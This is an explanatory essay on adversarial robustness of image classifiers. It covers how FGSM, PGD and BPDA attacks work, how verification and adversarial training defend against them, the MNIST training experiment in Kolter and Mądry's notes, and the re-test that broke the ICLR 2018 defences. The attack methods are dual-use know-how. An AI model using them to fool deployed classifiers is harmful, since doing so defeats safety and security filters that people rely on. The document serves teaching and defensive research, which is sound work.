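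The notes use images of handwritten digits that are 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier has 784 inputs. If every weight is +0.05 or −0.05 and ε is 0.1, changing one pixel can lower the margin by 0.005, and changing all 784 can lower it by 3.92. A classifier with a margin of 3 gives the right answer a probability of 95%. The attack lowers the margin to −0.92 and the probability to 28%.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise rarely causes a mistake. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the margin typically shifts by about 0.14, 28 times less than under the attack. A large number of inputs helps the attacker, because with four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, the margin would fall four times as far without any pixel changing more than before.

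The best δ depends on the weights and the class but not on the image, so a single pattern is the best attack on every image of a class. Zhang reran the notes' example, a linear classifier that tells zeros from ones, and found that the pattern looks a little like a white 0 on top of a black 1. The classifier misread only two test images before the attack, which raised its error rate to 18.7% with ε at 0.2. The notes report a sharper rise, which Zhang could not reproduce. The altered digits differed visibly from the originals, but Zhang doubted that they would fool a person.

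The worst case is known exactly, so training against it only requires subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin before computing the loss. Zhang's error rate under attack fell to 0.45%, while mistakes on unaltered digits rose from two to nine.

### Local search: the fast gradient sign method and PGD

A neural network applies many linear steps with a nonlinear function after each, so the loss no longer rises evenly in any direction. *Moving to neural networks*, a Korean summary of the notes' third chapter, lists two difficulties: a small change to the input can raise the loss enormously, and the worst change is much harder to find than in the linear case. The notes offer three strategies: an attacker can search for a bad change, and a verifier can either compute the worst one exactly or prove a limit on how bad it could be.

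The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original input, and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(gradient)

For a linear classifier, FGSM is the best attack derived above. For a network, it relies on the slopes at the original picture staying the same out to the edge of the perturbation set. In Kolter's lecture, the standard example is a picture of a panda that a network recognises with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step of 0.007, the network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. But Mądry and colleagues say the method is often ineffective, and in their notes they discourage using it for either attack or defence.

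Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves δ back to the nearest point inside. When each coordinate can change by at most ε, the attack resets values above ε to ε and values below −ε to −ε. Suppose the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter, peaks at a change of 0.06 and then falls. With ε at 0.1, FGSM jumps to 0.1 and overshoots the peak, while PGD with steps of 0.02 climbs to 0.06 and stays close to it.

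The gradient at an ordinary digit can be so small that plain PGD barely moves, so the code in Zhang's slides sets the step size to 10,000. The usual remedy is to use only the gradient's sign, as FGSM does. Gu (2021), in *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness*, course slides based on the tutorial, suggests a step α that is a small fraction of ε and a number of steps that is a small multiple of ε/α. The notes' own code fits this rule, with ε at 0.1, α at 0.01 and 20 steps. Each step needs its own gradient, so the attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

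Any δ that the search finds is a permitted change, so the loss it causes is a lower bound on the true maximum. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove a model safe, as Biggio warned in the 2025 keynote. In a small network based on one of Gu's examples, x₁ can lie between 0 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂. Each then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network adds the two results, and the attacker wants the largest total.

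A search that starts at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.15, where the total is 2x₁, raises x₁ to 0.3 and stops at a total of 0.6, because a slight change to x₂ makes no difference. A search that starts in the middle of both ranges reaches 0.7, with x₁ at 0.3 and x₂ at 0.4. This is why attackers restart PGD from several random points. Mądry and colleagues report that on real networks the restarts end at very similar losses. This is encouraging, but they concede that much larger maxima could exist where PGD can't find them.

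### Exact solutions and relaxations

For a network made of ReLUs, a verifier can in principle find the exact maximum. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. With the on and off units fixed, the network is linear. In the example, the unit that computes x₁ + x₂ is always on. If the other unit is off, the total is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 0.7, and if it is on, the total is 2x₁, which is at most 0.6. The true maximum is therefore 0.7.

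An integer program does the same for larger networks. It gives each unit a variable v that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input a is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, four constraints on its output z describe the ReLU exactly:

z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·v, z ≤ a − (1 − v)·l

Setting v to 1 forces z to equal a, and setting it to 0 forces z to be zero. For a given wrong class, the solver finds the permitted input that minimizes the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. If this minimum is positive for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the network's answer, which certifies that the network is robust on the original input. If the minimum is negative for any wrong class, the input that produces it is an adversarial example.

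The drawback is that the number of combinations can double with every hidden unit. Gu estimates that standard solvers can handle about 100 hidden units, though this depends heavily on the problem. The convolutional network used for digits in the notes has about 47,000. Training would be even harder because it would require solving an integer program for every example on every pass through the data, which Kolter and Madry rule out as impractical.

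Convex relaxation lets v take any value between 0 and 1, so a unit can be partly on. This turns the integer program into a linear program, which is much faster to solve. But the solution can now include combinations of values that no real input produces. In the example, with x₁ at 0.3 and x₂ at 0.4, the second unit receives −0.1 and should output zero. The relaxation lets it be half on and output 0.1, which gives a total of 0.8. Since the relaxed problem includes every combination a real input can produce, plus others, its answer is an upper bound on the damage.

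Interval bounds take less computation but are looser. The verifier computes the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it, as if those units varied independently. The first hidden unit can reach 0.7 and the second 0.2, so the bound on their total is 0.9. No input reaches that total, because the first value requires x₂ to be 0.4 and the second requires it to be 0.1.

| Method | Answer in the example | What it can prove | Cost |
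|---|---|---|---|
| Local search (FGSM, PGD) | 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the start | That a harmful change exists | One gradient per step |
| Integer program | 0.7 | That a harmful change exists, or that none does | Practical up to about 100 hidden units |
| Convex relaxation | 0.8 | That no harmful change exists, but only sometimes | One linear program per input and wrong class |
| Interval bounds | 0.9 | The same, less often | A few passes through the network |

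Suppose the network makes a mistake whenever the total exceeds 0.75. The integer program proves that the network is safe, but the relaxation cannot, because its answer of 0.8 is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.65 instead, the network is vulnerable, but the search that got stuck at 0.6 does not find the mistake.

Even linear programs are too slow to solve during training, because each one has about as many variables as the network has hidden units. Kolter's lecture describes a shortcut from his work with Eric Wong. Every linear program has a related problem called its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound, though not necessarily the best one. Training can therefore use a quick solution of the dual without solving the original problem.

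The lecture also shows why Kolter cared so much about proofs. He told the students that the attackers were winning and that the field needed to get out of the arms race. He listed the 2017 paper by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues among the heuristic defences, which he said kept getting broken. The fourth chapter of the notes he later wrote with Mądry describes training on PGD examples as the approach that works better in practice, and relaxation as the way to get guarantees.

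A certificate is also useful after training. Kolter points out that if a prediction stays the same everywhere within ε of the input a system receives, that input can't be an adversarial example made with a perturbation of size ε or less. A detector built on this rule would catch every such attack, but it could also flag harmless inputs that the verifier can't certify.

### Which changes are allowed?

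Everything so far assumes that somebody has chosen Δ. On one slide, Mądry asks "Which δ are allowed?" and lists examples such as changes that are small by some norm, rotations and shifts, changes that barely affect the internal features of a particular network, and "add the perturbation you need here". He calls this an important question "that we put aside", and ends the slide by saying that researchers still have to confront changes that are small in norm.

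A norm is a measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest coordinate in absolute value, so limiting it to ε gives the per-pixel limit used above. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Gu compares two changes to a pair of numbers, one that moves both by 7 and one that moves a single number by 10. Their ℓ2 sizes are almost equal, at 9.9 and 10, but their ℓ∞ sizes are 7 and 10.

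Kolter told his students in the spring that he was restricting attention to ℓ∞ "to keep things tractable". All the methods above depend on this choice. The limit on each pixel lets PGD return to the set by clipping, gives the integer program two simple constraints per pixel, and supplies the starting ranges for interval bounds. The ideal set in the notes is all the images that a person thinks look reasonably the same. It offers none of these advantages, and the notes call it "extremely hard to characterize".

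The choice can change which model counts as robust. Take two linear classifiers, one with a weight of 4 on a single input and the other with a weight of 0.05 on each of 80 inputs. If the attacker can change every input by 0.1, both lose 0.4 from their margin. If the attacker can change only one input, but by 1, the first classifier loses 4 and the second loses 0.05. Attacks on malware detectors are more like this second case, which is why the Cagliari group's defence for Android penalised the largest weight. The ℓ∞ formula penalises the sum of the weights, which is the same for both classifiers.

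### Gilmer's criticism of small-norm rules

Five months before the tutorial, Gilmer and colleagues had argued that this question should come first. One of the paper's authors was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce FGSM. They objected to defence papers that claimed a security motive but allowed the attacker only small changes to an input that somebody else had supplied. Such papers, they wrote, mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They proposed sorting attackers by what they are free to submit:

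- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and can make only changes that a person can't detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and can change it visibly, as long as the content survives.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker can submit anything that a person would take for genuine.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker can submit anything that carries a required payload, such as malware that still runs.
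- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker can submit anything at all.

Their best example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture or films a television screen to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers notice the changes but don't mind, because they are on the pirate's side. Such attacks already happen, but a limit of ε per pixel excludes them. A jailbreak seems closest to the unconstrained case, since a chatbot's user can type anything and usually has no onlooker to deceive.

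Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier research on spam and malware, where the limits had a realistic justification, and they don't object to studying small changes for reasons other than security. The second exemption covers part of the tutorial, which, according to its abstract, would go beyond security. It doesn't cover the opening, where Mądry's security examples were the eyeglass frames and the unintelligible voice commands, neither of which is a small change in norm. Kolter had come close to conceding this point in his spring lecture, when he showed three attacks on physical objects and noted that only one was possibly an ℓ∞ perturbation. Gu, teaching from the same material in 2021, added attacks that use a whole roadside billboard or project a phantom image onto the road, with no norm limit.

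The best argument for starting with small norms is that they are enough to reveal a failure. Enlarging Δ cannot lower the maximum, so a model that fails under tiny changes also fails under any wider set that contains them. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, likewise describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow intended small-norm examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

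That hope is the weak point, because success under a narrow limit doesn't imply success under a wider one. Mądry's slides mention that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool leading image classifiers. The notes say that a model trained against one kind of change "of course" won't resist a completely different kind, and that testing this is irrelevant except out of curiosity. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Mądry and Goodfellow helped write, turns this into a rule for researchers. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to 1.5 in ℓ2, an attack with small ℓ∞ changes outside that limit is useful research but doesn't count as a break. The rule is fair to people who propose defences, since it holds them only to what they claimed, but it allows a defence to pass every legitimate test and still be of little use against the pirate.

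*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that it is, partly because nobody can formalise what makes two inputs similar in meaning, and calls small-norm robustness the bedrock for other kinds. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also accepts small norms as a natural starting point, but reports that progress on the RobustBench rankings has levelled off well short of perfect robustness. The toy problem of small-norm robustness has therefore proved hard enough to be worth researching, but it looks less promising as a route to security than it did in 2018, because researchers are still working on the step that was supposed to be easy.

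## The companion notes' training experiment: from 71% to 2.8% robust error

Kolter and Mądry train a small network to read handwritten digits in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the fourth chapter of their online notes. They train it first in the ordinary way and then on attacked digits. The same attack makes the ordinary network misread about 71% of the test digits and the adversarially trained one 2.8%. Robust error is the share of digits that some allowed change would make the network misread. Both figures are lower bounds on it, because the attack may have missed changes that work. The chapter includes the code and its output, so a student can repeat the experiment.

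### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, justifies holding the worst change δ fixed while computing the gradient, even though δ depends on the parameters θ and so shifts with every training step.

Suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2 and the attacker can choose any δ between −5 and 5. The best choice is δ = θ, which makes the worst-case loss θ²/2. Its slope is θ, so at θ = 3 the true slope is 3. The shortcut holds δ at 3, which makes the loss 3θ − 4.5, and its slope is also 3. The shift in the best δ as θ changes doesn't affect the slope because the loss is flat in δ at its peak.

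The shortcut fails when the attack is bad. If the attacker's search stops at δ = 1, the defender computes a slope of 1 instead of 3. If it stops at −1, the computed slope is −1 and training moves θ the wrong way. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can also be misleading for neural networks when the search falls well short of the maximum.

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a course at EPFL in Switzerland, states the theorem in full. The perturbation set must be closed and bounded, and the loss must have a gradient in θ that varies continuously. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then

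gradient of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ] = gradient of loss(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to θ. If several changes tie for the maximum, the theorem gives a slope for each direction in which θ might move, and that slope is the largest of the ones that the tied changes give.

### Why it holds only approximately

PGD rarely finds the exact maximum that the theorem requires. Mądry and colleagues discussed this gap in their 2017 paper, along with the kink in a ReLU, where its slope jumps. They thought the kinks were harmless because training will almost never land exactly on one. For the inexact maximum, they applied the theorem to a smaller region in which PGD's answer is the true maximum. A training step then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region, but a change outside it may still raise the loss more.

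Ties between worst changes cause a further problem. Mądry and colleagues wrongly concluded in their 2017 paper that stepping against the gradient at any one of the tied changes lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. A similar one needs only two parameters, a and b, and an attacker with two options, which cause losses of 5 + a + 2b and 5 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 5. The gradient of the first is (1, 2), so a step of size 0.1 against it moves a to −0.1 and b to −0.2. The first loss falls to 4.5, but the second rises to 5.3, and the attacker switches to it. Lowering only a, by 0.1, would have reduced both losses to 4.9.

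Mądry and colleagues made an easy mistake in the proof. They showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. But when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

Latorre and colleagues proposed computing many worst changes and looking for a direction that helps against all of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their method gained robustness faster early in training. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the values inside a network. They say that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, tells students that the lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

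The strength of the attack seems to matter far more. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by FGSM, the one-step attack. It correctly classified 95.1% of test photographs altered by FGSM, but none of those altered by seven steps of PGD. When trained on PGD examples instead, the same network correctly classified 50.0% under that PGD attack. So the case for adversarial training is mostly empirical, and the theorem gives a reason to try it.

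### The training loop

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The network has four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, then a layer of 100 units and ten outputs. No pixel may change by more than ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take 100 training digits at random.
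2. For each digit, start from δ = 0 and take 20 PGD steps of 0.01, clipping every coordinate of δ to between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. Add δ to the digit, compute the loss on the result, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Average the gradients over the 100 digits and move the parameters a small step against the average.

The program makes ten passes through the training digits, each taking 600 rounds. It multiplies the gradient by 0.1 in the first five passes and by 0.01 in the last five.

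The training function is almost identical to the ordinary one except for the line that computes δ. The attack function returns δ "detached", which in PyTorch means that later gradient calculations treat it as a constant. This is how the code applies Danskin's theorem. Each round needs 21 gradient computations instead of one, so the experiment takes roughly twenty times as much computation as ordinary training.

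Kolter and Mądry also recommend mixing in some loss on unaltered examples, which tends to improve ordinary accuracy a little, and starting PGD from a random point. Without a random start, the network may learn a loss that is nearly flat exactly at each training digit and steep close by, so an attack that starts at the digit makes no progress. Their own run follows neither recommendation, so it could have this problem.

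### The results

| Passes | Ordinary training: unaltered digits | Ordinary training: under PGD | Adversarial training: unaltered digits | Adversarial training: under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10% | 66.69% | 6.89% | 17.02% |
| 2 | 2.20% | 68.76% | 2.05% | 6.23% |
| 5 | 1.44% | 69.66% | 1.07% | 3.41% |
| 10 | 1.06% | 70.83% | 0.85% | 2.83% |

The figures are error rates on the test digits. Ordinary training made the network better at classifying digits but slightly worse under attack. During the first pass of adversarial training, the network misclassified 71.5% of the attacked training digits, but after that pass its test error under attack was already a quarter of the ordinary network's.

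The adversarially trained network also made fewer mistakes on unaltered digits, 85 in 10,000 compared with 106. Kolter and Mądry call this an artefact of MNIST and don't expect it elsewhere. The 2017 results support this, since adversarial training raised the large CIFAR-10 network's error on unaltered photographs from 4.8% to 12.7%.

### Checking the result with other attacks

"Let's be very very careful," Kolter and Mądry write after the 2.8% result. A network trained against one attack will easily do well against that attack, because networks are good at whatever they train on. They therefore try others:

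| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error |
|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 2.58% |
| PGD, 20 steps (as in training) | 2.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 2.86% |
| PGD, 40 steps, "small" step size | 2.84% |
| PGD, 40 steps, random start | 2.84% |

The random start is the most informative of these checks because it tests for flat spots that training from δ = 0 might have produced, and it showed no sign of them.

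For the check with a "small" step size, Kolter and Mądry say they want a more "fine-grained" attack, but the code mistakenly sets the step to 0.05, five times the default of 0.01. At that size, PGD can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range in two steps. The label in the printed output also differs from the one in the code above it, so somebody apparently edited the code after running it, and the step size behind the 2.84% is uncertain. The error probably matters little, since the default step is already a tenth of ε, but the chapter offers no clear evidence about finer steps.

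The table may also understate the robust error, because each row counts only the digits that one attack got past the network. A real attacker can try all five attacks on every digit and needs only one to work, so the combined error is at least 2.86% and may be higher. Kolter and Mądry say a tester should still try other optimisers and multiple random restarts. Locus Lab (2019), the website of Kolter's research group, has a similar warning that a weak attack with poor settings can make a defence look successful.

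A public contest shows how much such persistence can add. In *MNIST challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack a network they had trained in a similar way, with ε at 0.3. After they released its parameters, FGSM caused errors on 3.64% of the test digits and a single run of 100-step PGD on 7.48%. Fifty random restarts raised this to 10.38%. The best attack submitted by August 2021 reached 12.00%. Restarts, which the chapter recommends but doesn't run here, thus added more errors than new methods did in nearly four years. The contest also supports the case for adversarial training, because the network still classified 88% of the digits correctly under the best attack.

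Another limitation of the chapter's attacks is that they all try to raise the loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a mistake. Cevher's slides give an example with four categories, where dog is the right answer. One attack might leave dog at 49% and cat at 51%, which is a mistake with a loss of 0.71. Another might leave dog at 26% and the others at 24%, 25% and 25%. The network is still right, but the loss is 1.35, so an attacker who maximises the loss would choose the attack that fails. The remedy is to maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the right one's, as Biggio and Roli do for evasion. This made no real difference on the contest network, where PGD with 50 restarts caused 10.29% errors with a loss of that kind and 10.38% with the ordinary one.

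Kolter and Mądry also plot the loss around a test digit in two directions, one following the sign of the gradient and one random. The ordinary network's loss climbs quickly, while the adversarially trained network's loss would look completely flat on the same scale. They conclude that the robustness appears genuine and that the network isn't just hiding the direction of attack. The plot covers only two directions in a 784-dimensional space, for one digit, and they admit that a steep direction could exist elsewhere. It illustrates robustness well, but the repeated attacks are better evidence.

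### When the attacker changes the perturbation set

All of these checks stay within the limit of 0.1 per pixel. As Kolter and Mądry expected, a network trained for one perturbation set can fail badly on another, even on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and then attacked it with changes of up to 2 in ℓ2 norm, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. Under this attack, the network classified 11.3% of the digits correctly.

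The reason was a shortcut in the first layer. Mądry and colleagues had found that their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, and that each of the three ignored pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit are black, and a black pixel that can rise only to 0.3 stays below the threshold, so the filters remove most of the attack. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold. But the gradient below it is zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow, so Tramèr and Boneh needed gradient-free attacks to find the weakness. This explains why Mądry and colleagues, testing with PGD, had reported that their network also resisted large ℓ2 changes. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had disputed that finding in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* before Kolter and Mądry gave their tutorial.

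In the chapter, Kolter and Mądry write that it would be "easy to extend" the method to several norms at once. The code is easy to extend, because the program can run one attack for each norm and train on whichever result has the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh did this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on MNIST and ended with about 50% accuracy, partly because the networks learned the same thresholds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, which Kolter wrote with Maini and Wong in 2019, did somewhat better by combining the norms inside a single attack, which tries one step for each norm and continues from the worst. It reached 58.4%, against at most 42.1% for the earlier methods in the paper's own tests. At least one attack still succeeded on more than 40% of the digits, even though MNIST is the easiest dataset in the field.

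### Training with interval bounds

*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) gives an example where PGD misses the worst case. To rule out such misses, Kolter and Mądry finish by checking what they can prove about their network with interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit can take from layer to layer.

At ε = 0.1, interval bounds certify none of the test digits for the adversarially trained network, so its certified error is 100%. The bounds become useful only below 0.001, and at 0.0001, a thousandth of the original ε, the certified error is 2.61%. The network may well be robust at 0.1, but the intervals get looser with each layer, and by the last one they are too wide to prove it.

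The remedy is to train on the bounds. For each wrong class, the program computes the lowest possible difference between the right class's score and the wrong one's. It then computes the loss as if all these lowest values occurred at once. The loss can only rise when a difference shrinks, so the result is at least as high as the loss from any permitted change. Training lowers this upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training lowers a lower bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) notes that training on such bounds also makes the finished network easier to verify.

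If this kind of training starts at ε = 0.1, the network ends up giving all ten digits equal probability and never improves. Kolter and Mądry therefore begin with one pass through the training data at ε = 0, raise ε in stages over the next nine passes, and then spend fifteen at 0.1. When ε first reaches 0.05, the error on unaltered digits jumps from 2.3% to 16.2% before it comes down.

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD, 40 steps | Certified error |
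|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | 0.85% | 2.86% | 100% |
| On interval bounds | 5.15% | 7.79% | 9.67% |

The interval-trained network's robust error must lie between 7.79% and 9.67%, while the other network's is known only to be between 2.86% and 100%. The two networks also differ slightly in layout, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

Which network is better depends on how far one trusts PGD. In the public contest, the best attack found 1.6 times as many errors as a single long run of PGD. If the same ratio held here, the PGD-trained network's error would be about 4.6%, still well below the other network's error under PGD alone. That is a guess, because the ratio comes from a different network and a larger ε, but it suggests that training for a guarantee adds more errors than it prevents, at least on MNIST. Tighter bounds reduce the number of added errors. *Provable Defenses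 against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) used a convex relaxation to certify an error below 5.8% at the same ε.

### What the code adds, and what the digits hide

Slides can show the min-max formula and a table of results, but a program has to specify every detail, including some that the formula leaves out. The attack function clips δ but never the altered image, so a pixel can end up at −0.1 or 1.1, outside the range an ordinary image file can store. The experiment's attacker is therefore slightly stronger than the one described. Readers can also catch mistakes in code, such as the step size and a call to `epoch_robust_err`, a function the chapter never defines. The program stops at that call until the student works out which function was meant. Mądry's group later took teaching through code further with the MadryLab *AdvEx Tutorial*,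 which pairs an exercise notebook with a solution notebook.

A student who runs the code also sees the defence work at the first attempt, largely because of the dataset. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white. A change of 0.1 turns 0 into 0.1 and 1 into 0.9, and rounding each pixel to the nearest whole number undoes it. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), an ordinary network with rounded inputs is about as robust as the one Mądry and colleagues trained. A single line of code that rounds the inputs could therefore have passed most of the chapter's tests, but it would be useless on colour photographs, where intermediate values matter.

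*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes another drawback that the error rates don't measure. MNIST networks trained to ignore small changes become more likely to ignore changes that matter, such as those that make a person see a different digit.

Robust overfitting, where robustness on test images gets worse as training continues, barely appears in the digit experiment but is a problem on harder data. In the notes, the error under attack rises only from 2.76% after seven passes to 2.83% after ten. In Cevher's results for PGD training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack peaks at 46.7% and ends at 39.9%. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, say this happens partly because raising the loss doesn't always cause mistakes. In Cevher's table, training against an attack that targets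 mistakes directly kept the final accuracy within half a point of its peak, though that peak was about a point lower than with PGD training.

Kolter and Mądry end the chapter with a section subtitled "leaving MNIST behind", which says that robust models for large problems are nowhere close to matching ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the best robust error they knew of was about 55%, and the best certified error was above 70%. By 2023, at least one model on the RobustBench ranking had reduced robust error to about 29%, still roughly ten times the 2.8% that a student gets on MNIST.

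## Broken defences and the teaching of adaptive evaluation

Kolter and Mądry had a recent reason to tell students to distrust good results. Earlier in 2018, Anish Athalye of MIT and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley had re-tested a group of newly accepted defences, and most failed. Mądry had commented on a draft of their paper. Over the next few years, Carlini and others tried to teach researchers to avoid such failures. Researchers changed how they tested their defences, but the defences kept failing.

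### The re-test of the ICLR 2018 defences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 papers on defences in 2018, according to the slides from Athalye and colleagues' conference talk. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine that claimed to resist a white-box attacker but offered no proof. For each defence, they stayed within the limits its inventors had set for an attacker and looked for an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

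Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Six of the seven fell completely and one partly:

| Defence | Idea | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turn each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
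| Input transformations | Crop, compress or reassemble the picture first | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flag inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switch off some units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Change the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Swap the picture for a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
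| Defense-GAN | Swap the picture for a similar one that a generator can produce | MNIST | 55% |

The inventors had reported much higher figures, such as 46% for PixelDefend, 50% for thermometer encoding and over 60% for the best input transformations. Defense-GAN survived in part by accident. Athalye and colleagues found an attack that would defeat a perfect version of it, but the actual program finds the nearest generated picture only approximately, and its errors made the attack fail. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

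The count of seven is slightly harsh because it includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which its inventors said they had not intended as a defence. Without it, the count would still be six of eight. Both defences that survived used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under pixel changes of about 8/255, and a variant kept 15% under changes half that size.

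### Three ways to spoil a gradient

A defence shatters gradients when it includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or a numerically unstable calculation. The attacker can run the defence unchanged but compute the slopes through a smooth stand-in for that step. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. For example, to attack thermometer encoding, which writes 0.66 as six ones followed by four zeros, they replaced each abrupt switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp. JPEG compression returns nearly the same picture, so its stand-in can be a step that returns its input unchanged.

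When a defence makes fresh random choices each time it runs, its gradients are stochastic, and those from one run may be wrong for the next. The remedy is to average the gradients over several runs, and ten per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning. The researchers who proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack covering many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of them reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

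Gradients vanish or explode when a defence repeats a calculation many times, because the slopes of the repetitions multiply. Over fifty steps, a slope of 0.5 per step gives a total slope below 10⁻¹⁵, and a slope of 2 gives one above 10¹⁵. The attacker can use a stand-in for the whole loop, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend, or search only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

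### A rounding step that looks safe

To see how a spoiled gradient gives a false measure of robustness, first consider an attack that uses the correct gradient. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1 from two pixels, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A picture of a cat has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, so its score is 0.1. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The gradient is (2, −3), so the attacker lowers x₁ to 0.5 and raises x₂ to 0.5. The score falls to −0.4, and the classifier labels the cat a dog.

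The defender now rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before passing the picture to the classifier. The cat's score is still 0.1, but a pixel nudged from 0.6 to 0.601 rounds back to 0.6, so the slope is zero for both pixels. With no slope to follow, FGSM and PGD leave the picture unchanged, even after a thousand steps. A tester who tried only these attacks would report that the classifier makes no mistakes. The earlier attack still works, because rounding leaves its pixel values of 0.5 and 0.5 unchanged.

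BPDA finds this attack by computing the slopes as if there were no rounding, which makes them 2 and −3 again. With steps of 0.01, the pixels reach 0.58 and 0.42 after two steps and still round to the original cat image. The third step takes them to 0.57 and 0.43, which round to 0.55 and 0.45, and the score drops to −0.15.

Rounding can also be a real defence, as it is for the nearly black-and-white digits in the companion notes. The gradient is zero there too, so a tester can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

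Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be spoiling gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes cause mistakes where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each sign is a case where an attack with some advantage does no better than one without it, which suggests that the attack with the advantage isn't working properly. The rounded classifier shows most of these signs. PGD still fails when the limit rises from 0.1 to 1, while about 30% of random changes within the original limit change the label from cat to dog.

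The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against the original white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples generated on another model. BPDA reduced the network's accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The network had not learned to resist strong attacks because it had trained against a weak one.

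### Turning the re-test into lessons

*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* won a best paper award at ICML, as a blog summary with the same title noted in August 2018. Athalye and colleagues made a second set of slides with the alternative title "Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations". At least one textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), teaches the three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

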